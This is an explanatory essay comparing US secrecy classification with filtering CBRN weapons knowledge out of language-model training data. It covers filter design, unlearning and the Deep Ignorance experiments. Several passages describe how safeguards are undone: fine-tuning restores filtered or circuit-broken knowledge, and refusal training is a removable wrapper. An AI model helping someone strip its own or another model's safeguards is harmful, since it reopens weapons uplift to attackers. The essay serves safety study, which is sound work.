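# Lessons from Government Secrecy Classification for Filtering Hazardous Knowledge out of AI Training Data

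## How states classify information and how developers filter training data

When a state classifies information, it formally decides that disclosure would damage national security and restricts who may see the information. Pretraining data filtering is a much newer practice among companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before training a model, the developer removes selected text from the training data so that the model never learns from it. In both cases, someone must decide which knowledge to restrict, and others must apply that decision to far more documents than the person who made it will ever read.

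The two practices also share some subject matter, since developers mainly filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The United States has classified information under presidential orders since 1940, and auditors, courts and statisticians have examined the results. Developers have filtered training data for only a few years and publish little about it, which is the main reason to look at the record of classification.

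### Classification in the United States

The American system is the best documented, because its rules are public and the Information Security Oversight Office, a small body within the National Archives, reports on it to the president. Presidents set the rules by executive order, a directive that binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009, appears to be still in force in December 2026. Other states use similar ranked levels. Britain has used Official, Secret and Top Secret since 2014.

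The American order lets officials classify information at three levels, according to the damage to national security that unauthorised disclosure could be expected to cause. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. The official need not write the damage down at the time but must be able to describe it if someone challenges the decision. The order forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it, and requires the lower level when there is significant doubt about which level applies.

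The first decision that a piece of information is secret is called original classification. Only the president, the vice president and officials who hold the power by written designation may take it. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, among them military plans, intelligence activities and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. It must also be information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. (Nuclear weapons information comes under a separate statute, as Restricted Data, whoever produces it.)

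Most classified documents come from derivative classification, in which someone marks a new document as classified because it repeats information already classified or covered by a guide. A classification guide is a written list of topics, with the level and duration of secrecy for each. A guide for an imaginary patrol aircraft might list its wingspan as unclassified, its maximum range as Secret until 2045, and a weakness in its radar as Top Secret. An engineer who mentions the range in a maintenance report looks up the entry and marks the paragraph Secret, without reassessing whether disclosure would cause harm. Each paragraph has its own marking, and the whole document takes the highest one. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years.

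To read a Secret file, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know, meaning that an authorised holder of the information has determined that the person requires it for a lawful government task. Two people with identical clearances may therefore have access to different documents.

The official who first classifies information should set a date or event for its declassification, normally within ten years and at most within twenty-five. Historically valuable records are declassified automatically at twenty-five years unless an agency obtains an exemption. Agencies may keep a few subjects secret past fifty years, including key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Members of the public can also request that a particular document be reviewed for declassification.

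In November 2026 the Defense Department was rolling out software to help it manage a growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). That month the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, discussed an Air Force briefing on the software, called the Automated Classification Management Environment, according to the board's blog post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*.

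### How a filter removes text before training

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce facts and procedures from its training data, but it does not store each document separately, so a developer cannot simply withdraw a page afterwards as an archivist can.

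OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, with sources that include the web archive Common Crawl, research and patent repositories, and government sites. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than fifty thousand years to get through it, so developers use programs to sort it.

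The filter that takes the least computation is a word list. A program searches each document for listed terms and flags it if they occur too often. A text classifier makes finer distinctions. It learns from examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless", then scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold *t* and drops every document that scores above it. A lower *t* removes more hazardous text, but also more of the chemistry and biology that the developer meant to keep.

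Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how a group at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built such a filter for CBRN text. They compared several scorers:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written "constitution" that sets out which content counts as harmful;
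- a "canary" model specialised in hazardous text, which flags a document when it predicts the words much better than an ordinary model does;
- a very cheap statistical classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words;
- a list of names of hazardous things, scored by how densely they occur in a document.

The group had no labelled documents to test these on, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Harmless samples were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and harmful ones were answers to questions about CBRN weapons from WMDP, a published test of hazardous knowledge. The group measured performance with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and *R* is the share of harmful documents that the scorer flags. The prompted large model scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned small one 0.94. Running the large model over a whole pretraining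 corpus would have been too expensive, so the group used the small one to scan it. Both scores are for text that a model wrote for the test, and web pages are much messier.

Filters can also work on units smaller than a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents a method that filters individual tokens, which is closer to marking each paragraph of a classified report than to withholding the whole file.

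### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning, unlike filtering, is applied to a model that already has the knowledge. One family of methods runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts it worse. Another tries to find the weights or internal signals that hold the knowledge and disrupt them. According to Chen and colleagues, existing methods often fail, either because users can still draw out the supposedly lost knowledge or because the procedure damages abilities the developer wanted to keep. How far filtering avoids these failures is an empirical question.

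Most familiar safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model and suppress its expression, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by screening what users type. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in *Deep Ignorance* that this approach could plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, runs it without that interface, so developers of these models have a particular reason to filter training data before release.

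### What developers report

In its model card for *gpt-oss*, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. GPT-4o's training data must therefore have gone through such filters too. A companion paper on the same models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. This is blunter than using a text classifier because it reduces the material on a whole subject, whether or not individual documents are dangerous.

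OpenAI is less specific about its newer models. In its September 2026 public summary for GPT-6 Astra, the company reports "safety filtering" of its datasets but does not name CBRN content. It also lists keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching (comparing digital fingerprints of files with those of known ones), but as ways to remove content that is illegal under EU law. Such content differs from what a biosecurity filter is meant to catch, which can include lawful virology papers. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data processing pipeline whose purposes include reducing personal information. Neither passage shows whether OpenAI still uses the GPT-4o filters or successors to them.

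Anthropic's position is similar, except that its researchers have published a CBRN filtering experiment in some detail. That experiment is not evidence that the company filters the Claude models it sells. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not name the subjects filtered. In the same document, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The filtering therefore did not prevent the model from gaining that ability, and for the general release the company relies on safeguards that act when people use the model.

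Surveys of the field treat filtering as an established option. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, lists filtering and unlearning as examples of a common type of mitigation. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the governance researcher Isabella Duan and colleagues, describes five current safeguard practices. Two of them, filtering and post-training techniques, act on the model itself. The other three are monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

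None of this shows how much text a given company removes, or by what criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and copyright concerns. Outsiders can read Executive Order 13526, but they have no comparable text for the filter on any of the commercial models above.

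### Which parts correspond

The nearest counterpart to a classification guide is a filter specification, which is whatever the developer uses to define what counts as hazardous, such as a constitution, a word list or a set of labelled examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* outlines how Anthropic staff revised the constitution for a text classifier. That classifier screens conversations, not training data, but the procedure would suit either. Staff rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked what it now flagged. An agency revises a guide in a similar way until the new text is ready, but its officials then read the guide itself. The text classifier learned the constitution only through examples that staff derived from it,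 so turning a sound rule into a program can still introduce errors.

The text classifier resembles an official who classifies derivatively, because both match new documents against someone else's decision about what ought to be secret. But the official usually knows which programme a document comes from and can telephone whoever wrote the classification guide, while the text classifier has only the document's text to go on.

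Declassification corresponds to retraining, but retraining takes far more work. A classified report stays intact in a vault, so releasing it takes only a review and a signature. To restore what a filter removed from a model, the developer must change the corpus and train again, which *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes as feasible only for well-resourced actors with access to the complete training infrastructure. A developer can partly restore the knowledge with less work by training the finished model further on the missing text, and a user can do so by pasting the text into a prompt. Both methods are also open to anyone who obtains the weights and the text and wants to undo the filter.

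| | State classification | Training-data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line | Officials with written authority from the president or an agency head | Staff whom the developer chooses |
| Written rule | Classification guide | Filter specification: constitution, word list, labelled examples |
| Who or what applies it | Classifying official | Text classifier or word list, with a threshold |
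| Usual unit | Paragraph, then the whole document | Whole document; single tokens in some experiments |
| Degrees | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Keep or remove; sometimes thin out a dataset |
| Who keeps access | People with a clearance and a need-to-know | No user of that model; every reader of the original source |
| Reversal | Declassification by date, review or request | Retraining, further training, or supplying the text in a prompt |
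| Material | Mostly information the government holds | Mostly text already published |
| Effect of one miss | Can expose the secret | Probably small if the model needs many examples to learn |

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most consequential difference is that a state mostly tries to keep adversaries from obtaining information it holds itself, while a filter mostly removes already published text from one model's training data and leaves it public elsewhere. At most, filtering denies people that model's help in finding, explaining and combining the text. This may still matter a good deal to someone without scientific training, but much less to a specialist who knows where to look. Classification can also cover information that has become public. Under the US classification order, a leak does not by itself declassify a document, so officials must keep treating it as secret even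 after newspapers have printed it.

Classification also lets states give some readers access to information while withholding it from others. A military physician with a need-to-know can read a secret study of a pathogen that the public may not see. A model trained on filtered data has the same gaps in its knowledge for every user, whether a physician, a vaccine researcher or a would-be poisoner. Developers who want to treat users differently have to do it by other means, as Anthropic does by giving vetted organisations a version of the same model with looser safeguards.

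The difference in the last row of the table may favour filtering. A single stray copy of a document can give away a secret, but a model seldom masters a subject from one page. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an early forum proposal for filtering, argued that models learned so inefficiently from individual examples that a filter could miss some hazardous documents and still cut the capability substantially. The argument is plausible, but it depends on an inefficiency that developers are working hard to reduce. It also applies only to what a model learns in training. The proposal conceded that a sufficiently capable model might find the missing material on the internet while in use, and models with web search can now do so.

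## Which knowledge counts as hazardous enough to remove

Before filtering training data, a developer has to decide which knowledge is hazardous. American secrecy law has long used two kinds of rule for similar decisions. Under a damage test, an official can classify a piece of information only if they can identify or describe the harm that disclosing it would cause. Under a category rule, the law defines a whole subject as secret, so any information within it is secret from the start, even if no official has looked at it. The executive orders on classification rely mainly on a damage test, while the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 apply a category rule to nuclear information.

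### The damage test

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, worked out how officials should apply the test in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. Quist wrote it under an earlier executive order, but the core of the test is the same today. When no classification guide covers a piece of information, the handbook recommends five steps:

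1. Define the information precisely.
2. Check that it falls in a subject area that the executive order allows officials to classify.
3. Check that the government controls it.
4. Decide whether it is reasonable to expect that disclosure would damage national security.
5. Record exactly why the information is secret.

The rules made the first and last steps optional. Quist strongly recommends both, because officials who later apply the decision to other documents need to know what it covers and why it was made. A U.S. Coast Guard instruction also requires a reasonable possibility of protecting the information once it is classified.

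The fourth step is the hardest. Quist's chapter on *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* lists six kinds of risk, three of which involve helping other countries develop weapons, improve them or produce materials for them. It also lists eight kinds of benefit from openness, such as faster scientific progress, lower costs and better public debate. The executive order did not require officials to weigh the risks against the benefits, but Quist thinks they should, and writes that in practice they usually did. Both lists include the credibility of the classification programme, because staff grow careless with secrets if their superiors release something important for a bad reason, and also if they have to guard what every expert already knows.

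The official must also estimate how much disclosure would help an adversary, which depends on what the adversary already knows. Quist cites an estimate that one type of warhead cost the United States about $10 million to develop, but would have cost about $2 million for a country that knew the successful approach. Disclosure also helps some adversaries more than others. The United States kept some methods of enriching uranium secret long after the Soviet Union had mastered them, because they would still have helped states without nuclear weapons.

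A damage test restricts only items for which someone can state the harm. Its main drawback is the expert time it requires, since each new question needs a person who understands both the science and the adversary. It also misses any danger that nobody foresaw. The test can also become a formality. In 1970 the Defense Department named the lack of a specific rationale as one of three major causes of overclassification.

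### Secret from birth

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress first considered a narrower bill that would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. A witness warned senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the law Congress passed in 1946 controlled nearly everything about atomic energy.

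Information that meets the definition is "born classified", or "born secret", which means it is classified without anyone having to decide that it is dangerous. The reasoning was that a new discovery in this field might be too important to leave unprotected until an official noticed it. The rule also covers information that the government neither owns nor paid for, so a private inventor without a clearance could, in principle, produce Restricted Data and have no right to possess it.

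The best-known case of the government classifying privately generated information is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Under regulations from 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may determine that such information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used that power on 26 June 2001, for certain information about SILEX. Secrecy News, an FAS publication, at first called this the only time the government had classified privately generated information under the Act, then published a correction. A serving and a former head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled earlier cases, including one involving laser fusion work at the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

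SILEX is an odd example of the doctrine, however, because new enrichment methods are the one area where Quist found an exception to it. Research on methods other than the two established ones could proceed openly until it showed a "reasonable potential" to separate practical quantities of material. The information became secret only at that point, which Quist calls "adolescence". Even the strictest category rule in American law therefore required someone to judge whether research had crossed a threshold.

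A category rule covers discoveries that no official anticipated, and applying it takes little expertise when the boundary of the subject is clear. But it also restricts much harmless material. In the early years of the Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the 1946 Act, scientists could not easily tell what they were free to publish, and two commentators urged the Commission to issue detailed catalogues of unrestricted data. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

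Officials apply something like a damage test when they decide whether to remove information from the Restricted Data category. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act relaxed this to "undue risk", which allows a benefit to outweigh a small danger. Quist observes that such weighing has always been essential in declassifying atomic information, but officials seem to have used it much less when deciding whether to classify other information. In practice, the category rule keeps everything in the category secret until officials apply the damage test. A training-data filter that removes a whole subject has no such later test unless the developer adds one.

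### The opposite default for fundamental research

The United States treats ordinary academic science as open by default. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, followed a National Academy of Sciences study, which concluded that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source.

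The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It distinguishes this from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification, and it must consider whether classification is needed before awarding the grant. Agencies may not add restrictions to unclassified work unless a statute provides for them.

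That last exception leaves room for laws such as the Atomic Energy Act. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum gave the administration a loophole. The principle has still lasted. The Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a later Defense Department memorandum that repeats it for the military's own contracts. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) has the looser aim of protecting sensitive science "without unduly slowing the pace of innovation".

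Much of the material that a biosecurity filter sorts through is published virology and biochemistry, which is fundamental research under NSDD-189's definition. The directive does not bind companies choosing their own training data, but a developer who removes such papers because of their subject is applying a stricter standard than the US government applies to the scientists it funds. The stricter standard may be justified, because the directive dealt with the Soviet Union, which had its own laboratories. A paper of little use to Soviet scientists might be more useful to an amateur with a chatbot to explain it.

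### Four premises for removing an item

The argument for taking a particular item out of a training corpus needs four premises:

1. The item would help someone cause grave harm.
2. That person could not easily get it elsewhere.
3. Its absence would hinder that person more than it hinders legitimate users.
4. The developer can describe the item precisely enough to find it.

A careful damage test checks each item against all four. A category rule treats the first three as met for a whole subject, usually because this makes the fourth easier to satisfy.

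**Help towards grave harm.** The main objection to this premise is that building a weapon takes practical skill that text does not convey, so removing documents would achieve little. Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets* quotes 1945 testimony to Congress by General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project. Groves divided the so-called secrets of the bomb into three classes. Some were established scientific facts that were not secret. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as purifying metals, which another country could work out with enough money, labour and time. The largest class was the skill of American workers and managers, which Groves did not expect any other country to acquire soon.

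Language models have weakened this objection. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened to a model and get a suggested cause, as they could from an experienced colleague but not from a book. Anthropic has judged that a recent model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, which suggests that a lack of skill is less of a barrier than it was. But models' ability to troubleshoot also counts against filtering, because it may rest on ordinary laboratory manuals, which hardly anyone would want to remove.

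The premise that the hazardous information is not easily available elsewhere looks false for nearly everything a filter removes, because most training text comes from public sources. Scientific secrets have always had a version of this problem. The physicist Louis Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that nobody can discover a number you keep in your head without your help, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is a fact of nature. Refusing to disclose that amount, he said, means only that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help". Users of a filtered model are in much the same position, since they must find the removed information without the model's help.

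When the Manhattan Project's leaders chose what to publish in the Smyth Report, their official account of August 1945, they allowed information that a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rule set a minimum for the effort that secrecy had to impose to be worthwhile. Quist knew of no other numerical guidance of this kind and thought it still made sense decades later. By that standard, an AI developer would keep virtually every published document in its training data, since a reader can obtain one in an afternoon.

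Delay can still be valuable. Before the United States entered the war, physicists there voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the American result might have changed the course of the German programme. But that result was unavailable anywhere else, and the Germans' own error caused much of the delay. A better defence of filtering is that 15 competent scientists are the wrong standard for an untrained person, who may find a published paper and be unable to use it. The American policy on enrichment methods likewise considered the weaker adversary as well as the strongest.

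**Removal hinders attackers more than others.** This premise is hard to reconcile with the previous one. Removing an item that is hard to find elsewhere hurts vaccine researchers as well as attackers, while removing one that is easy to find hurts neither group much. Governments have disagreed with their own scientists about this trade-off. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1953 that it could accept "a measure of slowdown in our own progress" as long as it was slowing unfriendly nations too. The physicist Leo Szilard had told the Senate in 1945 that internal secrecy kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could make enough uranium for a bomb, and that without this secrecy they would probably have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was a determined critic of the Army's rules, and nobody can test his claim.

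A committee that advised on declassifying the project's research in 1945 thought close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected such control to weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years.

For a filter, the premise depends largely on who uses the model. A virologist at a university has libraries, colleagues and journals to consult, and may barely notice the missing knowledge. An attacker working alone has fewer people to ask. But a student or a doctor in a poorly equipped hospital may be no better placed than the attacker, and students and doctors far outnumber attackers.

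To be removed, hazardous knowledge has to be described precisely enough to find. Quist complains of classification guides that cover "significant advances" in a technology without defining "significant". A guide precise enough to use usually has to be secret itself, at least in technical fields. Even careful drafters would struggle to be precise, because scientific secrets are diffuse. An invasion date takes a few words to pass on, whereas a method of producing weapons material may fill long reports, parts of which look like ordinary chemistry. The same fact can also appear in many forms. In an old story from the bomb project, a security officer reprimands a scientist for stating a pressure in metric units, although the Smyth Report had already published it in pounds per square inch.

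A developer who cannot describe the dangerous item can always mark the whole subject that contains it for removal. This pressure towards broad categories is probably the most serious weakness in the argument for removal, because a smaller share of a broader category satisfies the first three premises. The argument is strongest for detailed, recognisable instructions that are hard to obtain, which are likely to be a small part of any web archive.

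### How biological models draw the line

Some of the clearest filtering rules apply to models that learn from biological sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) describes data filtering as the safeguard of choice for such models. Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, left out a large set of viral proteins.

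Both are category rules, which suit the data because sequence databases generally record which organism each entry came from. A program can therefore remove a group of viruses by looking up a label. The Evo 2 rule removes the viruses that cause human epidemics, but also viruses that infect only crops and others that gene therapists use to carry treatments into cells. It does not remove dangerous bacteria, because it covers only viruses.

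A damage test would not exclude most of these sequences, because no reviewer could describe the harm from releasing the genome of one more tomato virus, particularly when anyone can download it. But these models gain ability from patterns across thousands of sequences, and each may contribute very little. If a dangerous ability arises this way, a reviewer who judges sequences one at a time could approve them all, and the resulting model would still be dangerous. This is the best reason for a category rule in this field, although it does not settle how wide the category should be.

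Maiwald and colleagues set out a range of possible widths. They define six nested sets of proteins that a developer might exclude:

- all viral proteins, plus close relatives from non-viral organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- proteins from influenza A alone

The narrower sets are closer to a damage test, since somebody has to judge which pathogens are "of concern". The widest set is based on a biological category, but even that has uncertain boundaries. Some non-viral proteins resemble viral ones so closely that a model might learn about viruses from them, so a strict filter has to remove those too. The width of a set is also a poor guide to the effect of filtering it, because most of the ability that the largest model lost in the experiments concerned a single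 family, the retroviruses.

A proposal by Jassi Pannu and colleagues for biosecurity data levels, a name that resembles the biosafety levels for laboratories, combines the two kinds of rule. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would tighten only for the data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities, such as measurements linking a virus's genetic changes to how well it spreads. Experts would judge the potential harm of each type of data in advance, and a new dataset would get the level assigned to its type, much as in a classification guide. It would be difficult to define the types and to revise them as researchers learn what models can infer from data that seemed harmless.

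### A virology textbook under both rules

Suppose a developer filtering text comes across a general virology textbook for medical students. Most chapters explain how viruses enter cells and copy themselves, how the immune system responds, and how vaccines work. A few pages summarise published experiments in which researchers changed the way a virus spreads. The book is "dual-use" because the same knowledge can serve medicine or a weapons programme.

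A reviewer applying a damage test would first have to choose what unit to judge. The whole book is too large, so the reviewer would go through it passage by passage. Nearly all of it only teaches biology, and the reviewer could name no harm from that. The pages on altered viruses are harder to judge because they reveal that a certain result is possible, which Quist counts among the ways disclosure can help an adversary. Yet a textbook summary leaves out most of the practical detail, and the original papers are in university libraries. The reviewer would probably keep the book, and might remove a paragraph or two if the filter can work on units that small. If the filter can only keep or drop whole documents, removing those paragraphs is unlikely to justify losing the rest of the book.

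The effect of a category rule depends on where the category ends. A rule against text about viruses that infect humans removes the book, along with public-health leaflets on measles. The Evo 2 boundary would keep little more than the chapter on viruses that infect bacteria. A rule against methods for making viruses more dangerous would keep most of the book, but writing that rule already requires a judgement about damage, and someone must still decide whether a one-paragraph summary counts as a method.

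The developer's text classifier would do neither of these things exactly. A damage test depends on facts that the classifier doesn't have, such as who might use the document, what else they could find and how much skill they have. Staff can apply one when they write the constitution or choose the training examples, but after that the classifier applies a category whose exact boundary nobody has written down.

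### Whether a model can be Restricted Data

The born-secret doctrine may also apply directly to AI models. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot's instructions for a nuclear bomb could well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled them from public sources. They rely mainly on the *Progressive* case of 1979, in which a court temporarily blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had researched from public information.

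Whether a model's weights count as Restricted Data may depend on how the model is released. If a company keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers could be Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might have been "born secret" when training encoded the information. A developer could then break the law by publishing a file that no official had examined.

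Criminal penalties under the Act require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think developers might meet the second condition more easily than they expect. The judge in the *Progressive* case appeared to infer the publisher's reason to believe from the harmfulness of the information. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models may soon pose nuclear and other weapons risks, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings.

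The argument is plausible but untested. The *Progressive* ruling was a preliminary injunction that does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case after others published essentially the same information. The 1998 regulations also allow only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, personally and in writing, to find that privately generated information is Restricted Data, so the government would presumably need such a finding before treating a company's weights as secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for testing models before release, which smaller developers without contacts in Washington could also use. They add that the federal Act may override state legislation on the same risk, such as the nuclear provisions of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

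If they are right, developers of open-weight models have a legal reason to filter nuclear text from their training data, but filtering would not guarantee compliance. The doctrine applies to information based on its content, regardless of how someone arrived at it. A model that never saw a weapons document but worked out a design from ordinary physics would be in the same position as the inventor without a clearance. Zhang and Henderson raise this possibility for AI systems that can do scientific research on their own. They also doubt that controlling information is the right approach once ordinary people have such systems, and suggest that governments may do better to intervene at a later stage.

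## What filtering and unlearning remove from a model, and whether it stays removed

A model that gives no useful answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen may never have learned the answer, may have learned it and lost it, or may still have it but not give it because the developer trained it to refuse. These cases look much the same to users. The difference matters once someone can alter the model, since restoring knowledge that is still in the weights should be easier than teaching the model something it never learned. Researchers therefore test a safeguard by fine-tuning the finished model (training it further on a smaller set of text) and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

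A method does not always produce the state it was meant to produce. A filter can miss documents, so the model learns some of what the developer meant to withhold, and unlearning can leave knowledge in the model that ordinary questions don't bring out. EleutherAI cites work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more fine-tuning can remove.

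### The Deep Ignorance filter

The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The group published it in August 2025 and a revised version in 2026. It tested filtering on proxy knowledge, in this case biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. This target knowledge came from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test. The test's creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers containing the proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology.

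The filter works in stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, extracts scientific terms from about 15,000 of the proxy papers. In a second pass it checks that each term is relevant to biological risk on its own. The group then drops terms that are too common in general biology, which leaves a blocklist of 6,178.
2. A program looks for these terms in every training document. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the web pages.
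3. A small text classifier, built on a language model called ModernBERT, reviews the remaining documents. It splits long ones into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

In a test that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. The classifier was used to keep some of the others in the training data. Its training examples were mostly scientific papers, which look little like web pages. The group therefore had a model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

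The group then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter removed every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web corpus, or roughly 34 million documents. The "weak" filter applied the same rule to the web corpus and used the classifier only in the final stage.

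| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, web corpus | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final stage | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, without seeing the options | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

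Guessing would score 25% on either form of WMDP-Bio. The group had to repair the test before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without being given the question. The multiple-choice scores in the table exclude those 405 questions. In the second form, the model is given only the question, and a program checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability.

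Filtering removed nearly all above-chance performance on the second form, but only 40% to 50% on multiple choice, perhaps because comparing the options lets a model use general biology and test-taking tricks. In Anthropic's experiment with a CBRN filter, Chen and colleagues found a 33% reduction relative to chance. The general scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes largely from one reading-comprehension test, so it is poor evidence that filtering makes a model better.

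These models are small and weak by the standards of 2026. The group stopped training when the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. Its tests measured recall of facts rather than the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. A much stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the biology it still has.

Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. EleutherAI suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from almost anywhere, because it needs no precise knowledge to do so.

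### Retraining the filtered models

To test whether the filtered models would stay ignorant of the removed material, the group fine-tuned the models on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps (one adjustment of the weights per batch of text) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had failed within a few hundred steps. All the models' WMDP-Bio scores rose, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model at the end.

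The group compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal signals. Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. But a small amount of retraining on the proxy papers returned the circuit-broken models to the unfiltered model's level. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text had a similar effect, so someone adapting the model for ordinary work could undo the safeguard by accident. Retraining on that text did not improve the filtered models' scores.

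In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The rising scores show that this claim is too strong. EleutherAI claims only "resistance" and expects enough good data to defeat the filter. The paper acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands at little extra cost. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, whereas training one of the models took more than 15,000 processor-hours.

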